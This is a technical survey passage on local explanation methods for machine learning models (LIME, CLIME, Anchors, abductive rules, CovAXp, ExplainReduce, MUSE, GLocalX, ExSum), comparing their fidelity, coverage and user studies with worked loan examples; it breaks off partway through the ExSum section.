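In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) used LIME with its default settings to explain a random forest trained on the half-moons dataset. They then measured the explanations' fidelity inside spheres of various sizes around each input. For the three inputs they plotted, fidelity was clearly worse in the small spheres than in the large ones, whereas a local method should do better in the small ones. The explanations for different inputs also had similar slopes, even where the forest's boundary ran in different directions.

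They compared default LIME with a version whose width they had tuned for each dataset, and with a new method that samples around the nearest point the model classifies differently, rather than around the input itself. The surrogate is therefore fitted to plenty of examples from both sides of the boundary. The table gives average fidelity near the inputs, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Sampling at the nearest boundary |
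|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width helped a lot on the toy dataset and very little on the four real ones. Moving the samples helped on all of them.

A width can also be too small for LIME to work. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a random forest trained on a wine dataset. With a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because nearly all the weight fell on the input itself, leaving the surrogate nothing else to learn from.

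Tan, Tian and Li (2023) show in *GLIME* that the default for images has a similar problem. The default width is 0.25, and a typical sample has about half of its superpixels greyed out. For an image with 20 superpixels, such a sample has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a sample with one superpixel greyed out has a weight of only about $10^{-7}$, and only about one sample in 50,000 has one or none greyed out. LIME's software also includes a small penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, and with weights this tiny the penalty dominates. In tests on 100 photos, the explanations had an $R^2$ of almost zero, so they predicted the model's output little better than a constant would. Two runs with different random seeds often highlighted different parts of the same image.

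Both groups fix this by drawing samples at the intended distance from the start. Tan and colleagues then got stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples, whereas LIME was still unstable with over 2,000. They also report much higher $R^2$, but they scored each method on its own samples, so some of the improvement may come from sampling a region that is easier to match. Gaudel and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they also tested whether the explanations found the important features in models where those features were known. For a logistic regression trained on Compas, a dataset about reoffending, their method found all the important features and LIME found 52%.

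The improvement mostly disappeared for decision trees and random forests. The output of these models is flat almost everywhere and jumps at certain thresholds, so a very local linear model has only zero coefficients. The loan model likewise approves everyone close in age and income to a 40-year-old earning 90 thousand, so "approved, whatever the features" is a perfectly faithful explanation in that neighbourhood but not a useful one.

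There is also no single correct width for each model. When Gaudel and colleagues explained three predictions of one neural network, the best-fitting widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. A theorem covered later shows that no explanation method suits every neighbourhood.

### Letting the user define the region

*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) replaces the width with a condition that the user writes as a logical formula, such as "male and without a college degree". Its tool, CLIME, samples almost uniformly from the inputs that satisfy the formula, then fits a linear model as LIME does.

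Since the region is now a definite set, the explanation's fidelity there is a definite number. Usually there are too many inputs to check them all, so CLIME estimates this number $\rho$ from samples. It takes enough of them to guarantee that the estimate $\hat\rho$ satisfies

$$P\big[(1-\varepsilon)\rho \le \hat\rho \le (1+\varepsilon)\rho\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

for an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$ that the user chooses. If fidelity is clearly below an acceptable threshold, CLIME stops early and reports failure.

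One test used random forests that predict whether a bank's clients will open a term deposit. Fidelity, averaged over 10 forests and 100 explanations for each, was 0.90 without any condition and 0.89 when impossible combinations of features were excluded. Restricting the region to clients the bank had never contacted before raised it to 0.98. The explanations also became more relevant. Without the restriction, they often listed details of previous contacts among the most important features, although these details can't vary among clients who were never contacted.

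In a second test, on census data, the models predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Explanations for men without a college degree had a fidelity of 0.68. Adding the condition that nothing is known about the person's capital gains or losses raised their fidelity to 0.98.

A fidelity of 0.98 isn't impressive if the model gives nearly everyone in the region the same output, since a constant would do almost as well. The guarantee also applies to uniform sampling, where a rare combination of features counts as much as a common one, so fidelity for the bank's actual clients could be higher or lower.

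The choice of region can determine whether an explanation reveals discrimination. Shrotri and colleagues tested an attack in which a model predicts reoffending from race alone when an input looks realistic, but switches to an irrelevant feature when it doesn't. LIME changes each feature independently, so most of its samples look unrealistic, and it ranked the irrelevant feature first in all 200 explanations. CLIME ranked race first in 60% of cases when the formula kept samples within two changed features of real examples near the input. When the formula allowed five or more changes, CLIME also ranked the irrelevant feature first almost every time.

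### How far readers take it

A LIME explanation lists features and coefficients. The software can also report how well the linear model fitted its weighted samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this score to users, but it doesn't show where the explanation stops holding. *VINE* (2019) makes the same complaint about local methods in general and argues that nobody could realistically debug a model by reading LIME explanations for 10 random records out of 100,000. Ribeiro and colleagues also propose choosing representative examples, which makes better use of the reader's time but still doesn't state the limits of each explanation.

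When a local explanation doesn't state how far it applies, people seem to decide for themselves. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied 40 participants in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers, none with a technical background. The researchers used SHAP, another popular method, which divides a single prediction among the features. Participants formed beliefs about the model's overall behaviour from these local explanations, but felt they understood it less after being tested.

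In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) measured how often people notice that an explanation can't answer a question. Their 316 participants saw either SHAP explanations of a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit, or curves showing how one applicant's score would change with each feature. They then answered ten questions, and the correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". Two of those six asked whether a pattern held for other applicants, and the other four asked for other information the explanation didn't contain.

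Participants who saw only a SHAP explanation with a brief description scored 67.6% on the questions the explanation could answer but 49.3% on all ten, which implies about 37% on the rest. A second group first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation, and their implied score on such questions was about 50%. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that did answer the question, and the implied score was about 73%. No group could use the chatbot during the test.

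The study didn't use LIME, and most of the unanswerable questions weren't about other applicants, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often people apply a LIME explanation too broadly. But in the earlier interviews by Xuan and colleagues, all nine participants assumed that the curves for one applicant would also apply to others.

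## Rules that state where they apply

Ribeiro and colleagues, who had also created LIME, designed Anchors to make clear which inputs an explanation covers. Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule, and anyone can check whether a new input meets the rule's conditions. If it doesn't, the rule gives no prediction. In one of their examples, a model labels sentences as positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight, which would mislead a reader who later saw "not" in a negative sentence. The anchor for the same sentence is "if the words 'not' and 'bad' both appear, then positive", which clearly doesn't apply to "not good".

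Precision is again the share of covered inputs on which the rule matches the model, and coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies, but Anchors measures both on altered versions of the input being explained. It looks for the rule $A$ with the most coverage among those whose precision is very likely to reach a threshold $\tau$, set to 0.95 by default:

$$\max_A \; \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{such that} \quad P(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau) \ge 1 - \delta$$

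LIME limits the size of an explanation and then minimizes its error. Anchors instead holds fidelity fixed and maximizes coverage, so the rule can be as long as necessary.

### How the search works

Anchors estimates precision by generating inputs that satisfy a rule and running the model on them. For tabular data, it keeps the features named in the rule and takes all the others from a randomly chosen real record. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so the search builds them up gradually:

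1. Start with an empty rule, which covers everything.
2. Form candidates by adding one condition that is true of the input being explained.
3. Sample inputs for the candidates, keeping a lower and an upper confidence bound on the precision of each one. The next samples go to the candidates that are hardest to separate, until the best ones are clear to within a tolerance of 0.1.
4. Keep the ten best candidates. This is called a beam search, and it protects against an early choice that turns out badly.
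5. If the lower bound for any of them is above 0.95, that rule qualifies as an anchor. Remember the qualifying rule with the most coverage.
6. Extend the ten candidates by another condition and repeat. Discard any extension that covers no more than the best anchor so far, because further conditions can only shrink it. Stop when no candidates are left.

Suppose the loan model approves a 30-year-old who earns 90 thousand, and the available conditions are "income at least 40", "income at least 60" and "aged 25 or over". In the first round, "income at least 40" fails with a precision of 93.3%, while "income at least 60" qualifies and covers 40%. A search that kept only the most precise candidate would stop there. The beam search also extends "income at least 40" by adding "aged 25 or over". This longer rule has perfect precision and covers more, at 48%, so the search returns it. If the user had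 set the threshold at 0.93, "income at least 40" would have qualified alone and covered 60%.

### How broad the rules are

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on three tabular datasets, with a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network for each. On held-out data, average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. Average coverage ranged from 1.1%, for the neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, to 28.6%, for the logistic regression that predicted bad loans.

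"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" compares its rules with LIME explanations. When a simulated user applied LIME to every input, the user's predictions were right between 66% and 81% of the time. In a second comparison, the user applied LIME only when its linear model was confident enough, with the cut-off chosen on the test data to match the precision of Anchors. Neither method consistently covered more inputs. For the logistic regressions, LIME covered 21.6% of the Adult income data and Anchors 10.7%, but on the loan data LIME covered 12.2% and Anchors 28.6%. No real user could find those cut-offs, so the main advantage of Anchors is that people know where a rule applies.

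Coverage also depends on the input. For one person in the Adult data, the model gave a 57% probability of a high salary, so almost any change would have reversed the prediction. The anchor needed nine conditions, including the person's race, occupation and marital status. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that such a rule gives little insight beyond showing that the case is close to the decision boundary, and that a LIME explanation may be more useful there.

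In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) show how much the type of model matters. They ran Anchors on single decision trees, random forests and LightGBM, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table averages their results over the 13 datasets on which Anchors finished. It also includes rules from a logic solver, which come with a guarantee.

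| Model explained | Method | Conditions per rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Anchors | 2.2 | 27% |
| Decision tree | Solver | 2.7 | 40% |
| Random forest | Anchors | 2.7 | 21% |
| Random forest | Solver | 35 | 7% |
| LightGBM | Anchors | 44 | 3% |

Precision was at least 98% throughout. The LightGBM average would be even worse without a dataset about autism, where Anchors' rules had only 1.55 conditions and covered 11% of inputs. On the other twelve datasets, the rules had between 15 and 142 conditions and covered between 1% and 5%. Takemura and Inoue measured coverage on 100 inputs at a time, and each rule covers the input it was made for, so a rule with 1% coverage covered practically nothing else, which makes its perfect precision trivial.

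These differences appear even between models that perform about equally well. On a dataset about credit in Taiwan, the decision tree, the random forest and LightGBM all had an accuracy of 81% or 82%. Anchors explained the forest with 1.6 conditions that covered 61% of inputs, but its explanations of LightGBM needed 142 conditions and covered 1%.

Takemura and Inoue suggest that the precision requirement forced Anchors into these very specific rules, but this can't be true of boosted trees in general. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues explained 400 boosted trees trained on the Adult data, and two well-chosen anchors together covered 65% of inputs with high precision. Settings or data encoding may therefore explain some of the LightGBM result.

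Anchors also sometimes misses a broader rule. For the decision tree on the autism data, the solver found single-condition rules that were always right and covered 62% of inputs, while Anchors' rules had slightly more conditions and covered 11%.

### Whether people know when to stop

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. In the tabular tasks, the students looked at ten of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on ten new inputs. They did this again after seeing one explanation and after seeing a second. Each student saw LIME explanations for one dataset and anchors for the other. The students also predicted how a model would answer 20 questions about a photo, before and after seeing an explanation. They saw a LIME explanation for one photo and an anchor for another. The researchers told them to answer only when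 very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The table gives the results before any explanation and after the first.

| Task | Answered: none | LIME | Anchors | Right when answered: none | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 80% | 89% | 43% | 55% | 68% | 100% |
| Re-arrest | 64% | 55% | 25% | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Photo 1 | 40% | 72% | 32% | 62% | 58% | 93% |
| Photo 2 | 31% | 54% | 27% | 68% | 76% | 99% |

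Students with anchors answered less often, were almost always right when they did, and took about half the time or less in three of the four tasks. On the first photo, students were much more willing to answer with LIME than with no explanation, but slightly less accurate. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

Multiplying the two sets of percentages gives the share of all inputs that students predicted correctly, which was higher with LIME on all four tasks. On the Adult data, students with LIME predicted about 61% of inputs correctly and 28% wrongly, while those with anchors predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. Which result is better depends on how much worse a wrong prediction is than no prediction. For re-arrest, LIME was plainly better after one explanation, because students answered more than twice as often with the same precision.

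After the second explanation, precision on the re-arrest data fell to 73% with LIME but stayed at 96% with anchors, and students with anchors answered 45% of the questions. On the Adult data, however, precision with anchors fell to 87%, slightly below LIME's 90%. The study had only about 13 students in each group, all familiar with machine learning, so it is better evidence that a stated region makes people more cautious than of exactly how much more.

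### Why the shortest rule wins on text

For text, Anchors in practice returns the rule with the fewest words that is precise enough, because shorter rules tend to cover more documents. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) explain in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that calculating coverage directly on real documents takes a lot of computation, and is impossible if the user has no collection of documents.

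The way the software alters texts gives another reason. By default, it replaces each word outside the rule with a meaningless placeholder with probability one half. When no words are protected, a rule that names $k$ words therefore applies to a sample only if all $k$ survive, which happens with probability

$$\text{cov}(A) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

This coverage depends only on the length of the rule. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) therefore describes maximizing coverage and minimizing length as equivalent here. But this coverage is a poor guide to how many real documents a rule applies to. A rule that names "good" and one that names "scrumptious" both have a coverage of 50%, although the first applies to far more restaurant reviews.

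A short rule can also leave out much of what the model does. Lopardo and Garreau built a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, Anchors returned only "good". That word is sufficient for a positive label, but a reader wouldn't learn from the rule that "not" and "bad" together are also sufficient. However, Lopardo and colleagues prove that for an idealized version of Anchors and simple linear classifiers, under mild conditions, the rule contains only words that push towards the prediction and adds them in order of influence.

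The same cautions about coverage apply to language models. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used Anchors to explain how Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, classified the sentiment of film reviews. The rules had 4.3 conditions on average and a coverage of about 10%, measured on altered versions of each review. Each rule took about eight and a half minutes to find. Reusing partial rules from similar reviews cut this to about one minute, with one more condition per rule and a coverage of 9%.

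### Raising precision to certainty

An abductive explanation is a set of conditions that guarantees the model's output. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, define it as a set $E$ of the input's own feature values that meets two requirements. Every possible input $y$ that shares those values must get the same output,

$$\forall y: \; E(y) \rightarrow f(y) = f(x)$$

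and removing any value from $E$ must break this guarantee. Such a rule has a precision of exactly 1, whatever the distribution of inputs. Unlike the exact rule lists for whole networks, it only has to account for one prediction.

The model approves a 30-year-old who earns 50 thousand. Income alone doesn't guarantee approval, because the model rejects a 22-year-old with the same income. Age alone doesn't either, because the model rejects a 30-year-old who earns 10 thousand. The only abductive explanation is therefore "income 50 thousand and age 30". For a 30-year-old who earns 90 thousand, "income 90 thousand" is enough, since the model approves anyone with that income.

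Logic solvers find these explanations by searching for exceptions. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) encodes a random forest as a set of logical constraints and uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all be true at once. A simple procedure starts with all the input's feature values and tries to remove each in turn. For each attempt, the solver searches for an input that keeps the remaining values but gets a different output. The value is removed only if no such input exists. The values left after one pass form an abductive explanation.

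The procedure needs only one search per feature, but each search can be hard because checking whether a set of values guarantees the output is co-NP-complete. In practice, the procedure is often fast. For all but one of the random forests in Takemura and Inoue's comparison, the solver took less than four seconds per explanation on average.

The rules about exact incomes are too narrow to be useful, so tools for tree models use the trees' thresholds instead. The 30-year-old who earns 90 satisfies "income at least 40", "income at least 60" and "aged 25 or over". The prediction now has two abductive explanations, "income at least 60" and "income at least 40 and aged 25 or over". The solver returns one or the other depending on which condition it tries to remove first.

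### Why guaranteed rules can be long and narrow

A single exception, however unlikely, breaks a guarantee. This hardly matters for a single decision tree, since one path through the tree already gives a short rule with no exceptions. In Takemura and Inoue's comparison, the solver's rules for decision trees had no exceptions and still applied more broadly than those from Anchors on most datasets.

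In a random forest, many trees vote, each with its own thresholds. A guaranteed rule must ensure that most trees vote for the prediction whatever values the other features take, even those that turn the most trees against it. The solver's rules for forests therefore had 35 conditions on average and covered 7% of inputs, whereas Anchors used 2.7 conditions and covered 21%. Takemura and Inoue had switched off the step that merges redundant thresholds. Merging them would leave fewer conditions to read but wouldn't increase the coverage.

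Some of the exceptions can't occur. If a model behaves oddly for pregnant men, a rule may need an extra condition just to exclude them. Cooper and Amgoud discuss a definition that checks only the inputs that satisfy known constraints, such as "only women can be pregnant". They prove that every ordinary abductive explanation of a possible input contains one that is valid under the constraints, so using the constraints can shorten rules and never requires longer ones. For example, if nobody under 25 earned between 40 and 60 thousand, "income at least 40" would guarantee approval for every possible applicant, and the rule wouldn't need the age condition.

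Constraints can also make a narrow rule look as good as a broad one. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both abductive explanations with one condition each, but the second is superfluous because the first already covers everyone it covers. In another example, the number of such superfluous explanations grows exponentially with the number of features.

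### The broadest guaranteed rule

To solve this, Cooper and Amgoud choose explanations by their coverage. A coverage-based explanation, or coverage reason, is a guaranteed rule whose region isn't strictly contained in that of any other guaranteed rule for the same input. "Woman" is therefore a coverage reason, but "pregnant" isn't. In the example with exponentially many explanations, only one is left.

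An input can still have several coverage reasons. In the loan example, only "income at least 60" covers people under 25 who earn over 60, and only "income at least 40 and aged 25 or over" covers older people who earn between 40 and 60. Neither region contains the other, so both rules qualify, even though the second covers more applicants.

The second rule also shows why a broad rule may have to be long. Two weak conditions can admit more people than one strong condition, so choosing the shortest rule, as Anchors does for text, would select the narrower region here. PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons*, a guide to software that computes these explanations, gives a much larger example from a dataset of credit applications. The model is a random forest of 100 trees that test 1,473 different yes-or-no conditions, and the coverage reason for one applicant contains 473 of them. The software reduces these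 to nine readable conditions by merging overlapping thresholds. One of the nine requires a feature's value to be between 4.5 and 18.5.

Nine conditions are manageable, but the rule uses nine of the dataset's 14 features and fixes six of those to a single value each. Even the broadest guarantee can therefore be quite specific. Cooper and Amgoud find that constraints make the search for an explanation considerably harder, so coverage reasons are also more difficult to compute.

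### Allowing some exceptions

Checking a rule against only a sample of inputs takes less computation. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, KR conference, 2026) presents a method of this kind, CovAXp. It compares the input being explained with each sampled input that got a different output, and lists the features on which the two differ. A rule that includes at least one feature from every list excludes all of those inputs.

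Suppose the loan model approves a 30-year-old who earns 50, and the sample contains three rejected applicants. The first is 22 and has a similar income, so only age separates this applicant from the approved one. The second is also 30 but earns 20, so only income separates them. The third differs in both. The rule has to include age to exclude the first applicant and income to exclude the second, and these two conditions also exclude the third.

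Finding the shortest such rule is computationally hard, so CovAXp uses a shortcut. It first tries the features that exclude the most remaining inputs, with a small bonus for features whose values are common among inputs with the same output. It rejects any feature that would make an earlier one redundant. The user can let it stop early, once the rule excludes a chosen share of the inputs with different outputs (the true negative rate). In the loan example, a user who tolerates a few wrongly covered applicants could drop the age condition.

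The researchers tested CovAXp on random forests for 35 datasets, with a sample of up to 10,000 real training examples each. With no exceptions allowed, its rules averaged 2.48 conditions, close to the minimum possible of 2.36, and took about a tenth of a second to find. Anchors' rules averaged 4.16 conditions and took about a minute, but they covered 26% of the sampled inputs with the same output, while CovAXp's covered 13%. When the researchers lowered the required true negative rate to 0.96, Anchors' average, CovAXp's rules became shorter than Anchors' on 30 of 34 datasets. On 28 datasets they were also shorter than the shortest possible rules with no exceptions.

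A rule with a true negative rate of 96% can have a much lower precision. The loan model rejects 44% of applicants, so such a rule could wrongly cover up to 1.8% of all applicants. Its precision would be about 96% if it also correctly covered 48% of applicants, but 74% if it correctly covered only 5%. The setting is therefore least reliable for narrow rules, and a user should check precision as well.

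### Artificial samples and real inputs

For tabular data, the evidence mostly suggests that Anchors rules stay precise on real inputs, despite the common objection that their precision is measured on artificial ones. Ribeiro and colleagues measured precision on real held-out records, and seven of their nine averages were above 95%, with the lowest at 93.4%. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues found an average of 97% on real training examples. Some rules were weak despite this high average, and for 80 of the 322 predictions they analysed, the anchor's true negative rate was below 0.96.

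The objection is much stronger for text. Lopardo and Garreau tested a classifier that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". When a review said "very" four times, the rule included both words. When it said "very" five times, the rule included only "good". This happens because the sampling procedure removes each occurrence independently. It removes all four in one sample out of 16, so "good" alone has a precision of 93.8% and fails the threshold. It removes all five in only one sample out of 32, which raises the precision to 96.9%, enough to pass. The shorter rule predicts a positive label for every real review that says "good", but the classifier rejects those that don't also say "very".

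Ribeiro and colleagues originally replaced words with similar ones of the same part of speech, which produces more natural sentences than placeholders do. For images, they kept the patches named in the rule and put a different picture behind them. They acknowledge that the resulting images are unrealistic and that these rules can't be used to compare explanations across images.

Testing rules on a sample of real inputs avoids strange sentences and pictures, but the rules may not hold outside the sample. Two rules with different predictions may therefore apply to the same new input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this kind of conflict possible, though unlikely, for anchors too. Rules guaranteed to hold for all possible inputs can't conflict in this way, because the model gives each input only one output.

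Rules that state where they apply also stay equally precise when the mix of applicants changes. The rule "income at least 40" becomes less precise when more applicants are young. If half of the applicants are under 25, "income at least 40 and aged 25 or over" is still right every time, but its coverage falls from 48% to 30%.

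## Combining many local explanations into one summary

A single Anchors rule usually covers only a minority of inputs, so it can't describe a whole model. An alternative is to generate hundreds of local explanations and keep a few that together cover nearly all inputs. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) takes this approach, and its main finding is that about five local explanations can often match a model as well as 500.

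### How ExplainReduce picks a few explanations

The method relies on local explanations being redundant. If a model's output changes smoothly, similar inputs have similar explanations, so an explanation fitted to one input often works for many others. ExplainReduce uses this in four steps:

1. Generate a large set of local explanations, 500 by default. Any method will do if its explanations can make predictions, as LIME's can.
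2. Apply every explanation to every training input and record the error, meaning the gap between its prediction and the model's output.
3. Build the summary by repeatedly adding the explanation that improves it most, until it has $k$ of them. These are called proxies.
4. Assign each training input to the proxy with the smallest error on it.

There are three versions of step 3, which define "improves" differently. Let $L_{ij}$ be the error of explanation $i$ on input $j$, let $n$ be the number of inputs, and let $S$ be the set of proxies. One version maximizes coverage $C$, and another minimizes the average error $E$:

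$$C(S) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\big\{\,j : \min_{i \in S} L_{ij} \le \varepsilon\,\big\}\Big| \qquad E(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{i \in S} L_{ij}$$

An input counts as covered if at least one proxy has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on it. The third version gives equal weight to coverage and reducing error, and had the best overall balance in the experiments.

There are about 255 billion ways to choose five explanations from 500, so step 3 doesn't try them all. A theorem guarantees that repeatedly adding the explanation that increases coverage most achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In practice, this method does much better. When Seppäläinen and colleagues used it to choose five proxies from 100 LIME explanations on four datasets, it covered 78% to 86% of inputs, compared with 80% to 87% for the best possible choice.

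In the loan example, suppose the candidates are "approved if income is at least 40, otherwise denied" and the same rule with a threshold of 60. The first matches the model for 96% of applicants and the second for 84%, so the search picks the first. It then adds the second, which matches the model for the remaining 4%, applicants under 25 who earn between 40 and 60. Together, the two rules match the model for everyone, as long as each applicant gets the right rule.

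### Five explanations against 500

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on 12 datasets. The table shows the number of examples in each.

| Model explained | Predicting a number | Choosing a class |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Life expectancy (2,938), molecules (133,766) | Income (48,842), telescope signals (13,376) |
| Random forest | Synthetic data (5,000), air quality (7,355) | Lost customers (5,000), particle jets (266,421) |
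| Boosted model | Gas turbine emissions (36,733) | Higgs bosons (100,000), spam (4,601) |
| Support vector machine | Car prices (2,059) | |

The error on inputs that weren't used to generate the explanations fell quickly with the first few proxies, then levelled off at around five proxies. On most datasets, five proxies roughly matched the full set of local explanations, and sometimes they did better. This is probably because an explanation fitted around one input can pick up quirks of that neighbourhood, whereas the selection favours explanations that work for many inputs.

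However, a summary that matches all 500 local explanations may still not match the model. On the income dataset, a single linear model fitted to all the data had a lower error on new inputs than the full set of local explanations. It was within the error tolerance for only about 60% of training inputs, fewer than the proxies, but that comparison favored the proxies because each input could use whichever one suited it best. In another comparison, the local explanations were simple rules that predicted the model poorly, so every way of summarizing them matched the full set with very few rules.

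*CFIRE* (2025), which also combines local explanations into global rules, reports that the choice of local method can strongly affect the quality of the result.

### The assignment is part of the explanation

ExplainReduce assigns each training input to the proxy whose output is closest to the model's. This doesn't work for predicting the model's output on a new input, because that output isn't known yet. Seppäläinen and colleagues therefore find the training input with the most similar features and use its proxy.

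The reported errors on new inputs therefore depend on the five simple proxies and also on a stored set of training inputs, the proxy assigned to each input, and a way of measuring similarity. A reader can keep five short formulas in mind, but not the rest, so counting only the proxies underestimates the size of the explanation.

The loan model needs only one condition to assign the income rules. Applicants under 25 get the higher threshold, and everyone else gets the lower one. With the two income rules, that makes three conditions, so the summary is as long as the full model. Looking up the most similar past applicant would avoid stating the age condition, but a 25-year-old might then get the threshold meant for a 24-year-old.

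In an extreme case, a summary's accuracy comes entirely from the assignment of inputs to proxies. Suppose one proxy always predicts "approved" and the other always predicts "denied". Together they would have 100% coverage and no error on the training inputs, because one of them is always right. The same is true for any model with only two possible outputs. On a new input, this summary would repeat the model's decision on the most similar past case, which might predict the model quite well without explaining anything about how it decides.

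Seppäläinen and colleagues name a related limitation: their method ignores how the inputs assigned to each proxy are spread out. They suggest arranging the data so that each proxy's inputs form a continuous region. If such a region also had a short description, readers could assign inputs to proxies themselves.

### Covering features or covering inputs

LIME includes a method for choosing representative explanations, called submodular pick. The user decides how many explanations to read. The method then scores each feature by the size of its coefficients across all the explanations, and greedily picks explanations that together include the most important features, counting each feature only once.

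The score measures coverage of features rather than inputs. If an explanation of the loan model's decision about a 24-year-old who earns 50 mentions both age and income, no other explanation would add to the score, but the reader still wouldn't know how the model treats older applicants.

Covering features helps people find ones that a model shouldn't rely on. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to improve a classifier that separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. In each of three rounds, a worker read ten explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. On average, three rounds removed 200 words when submodular pick chose the explanations and 157 when they were chosen at random. Submodular pick also led to classifiers that were more accurate on new web pages.

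Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, object that a collection of LIME explanations doesn't specify where each one applies. Their method, MUSE, produces two-level decision sets, which explicitly state the region each group of rules covers. Instead of starting from local explanations, it collects combinations of conditions that are common in the data, then searches for a set of rules that agrees with the model, covers many inputs, rarely applies two rules to the same input, and uses few conditions. Users can limit the size of the set and choose which features define the regions. For example, a doctor could ask how a model behaves for patients who smoke.

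In one test, MUSE explained a neural network that predicts depression from health records. Its explanations reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. Its rules covered 95% to 98% of inputs, and few inputs satisfied more than one rule. The explanation includes the conditions that assign inputs to rules, so they count toward its measured size.

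Text classifiers are harder to summarize this way. *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) reports fidelity between 83% and 88% for MUSE on three tabular datasets, but only between 72% and 75% on three text datasets, where the rules' conditions were the presence of particular words. In *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction* (2020), raising the limit from 10 rules per class to 50 increased MUSE's fidelity to one neural network from 61.5% to 79.3%.

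### What merging rules costs

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) merges local rules instead of choosing among them. It repeatedly combines the two sets of rules that cover the most similar inputs. If overlapping rules have the same output, it replaces them with a broader rule. If their outputs differ, it keeps the more faithful rule and narrows the other. It accepts a merge only if the result doesn't worsen a score that rewards high fidelity and short rules. At the end, it drops the least faithful rules.

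Merging rules can make them less precise, as the loan example shows. The rules "income at least 60, so approved" and "income at least 40 and aged 25 or over, so approved" are both always right, and together they cover 56% of applicants. To merge them, GLocalX would take the wider income range and drop the age condition, because only one of the rules has it. The merged rule, "income at least 40, so approved", has one condition instead of three and covers 60% of applicants, but precision falls to 93.3%.

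In a test on the Compas data about reoffending, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, whose predictions matched a random forest's in 86% of cases. The six rules are harder to use than they look, because three are special cases of another rule in the list and some contradict each other. For example, one predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences won't reoffend, while another predicts that anyone whose past time in prison is below a certain limit will reoffend. If a man meets both descriptions, the more accurate rule applies, so a reader needs to know each rule's accuracy as well as its conditions.

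### Setting the balance between coverage and fidelity

Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, let the user control the tradeoff directly. Each of their local explanations covers the inputs within a fixed radius. The user sets a minimum fidelity $\varphi$ and a maximum number of explanations $K$, and an integer-programming solver, which optimizes over yes-or-no choices, finds the set $\gamma$ with the most coverage:

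$$\max_{\gamma}\; \text{Cov}(\gamma) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{Fid}(\gamma) \ge \varphi \;\text{ and }\; |\gamma| \le K$$

Here a set of explanations has the fidelity of its worst member, so very good explanations can't make up for a bad one.

They tested this on a random forest that sorted people into four patterns of Parkinson's disease progression or a healthy group. With the minimum set at 0.9, the summary reached a fidelity of about 0.9 but covered only 40% to 50% of the data. Decision trees fitted to the whole model covered everyone with a fidelity of about 0.7. The trees matched the model for more people, but the summary was more reliable for the people it covered. Those people may have been easier to explain, so a fairer test would compare both methods on that group.

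The summary had no such advantage when the random forest only predicted whether someone had Parkinson's disease. The decision trees were at least as faithful and still covered everyone.

### Staying true by being vague

All these summaries predict a definite output, so they become inaccurate when they cover too much. A vague summary can avoid being wrong by ruling out very little. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) provides a way to measure how much a summary rules out, for summaries that describe how much each word contributes to a model's output rather than the output itself.

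Zhou and colleagues used SHAP to explain a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. SHAP gives each word a score, which is high if the word pushes the model towards "positive". In one sentence, "memorable" scored 0.48, and a reader might conclude that very positive words generally get high scores. ExSum turns this impression into a rule that specifies which words it applies to and the range in which their scores should fall. It then measures three things:

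- **Coverage** is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- **Validity** is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range. It plays the same role as fidelity.
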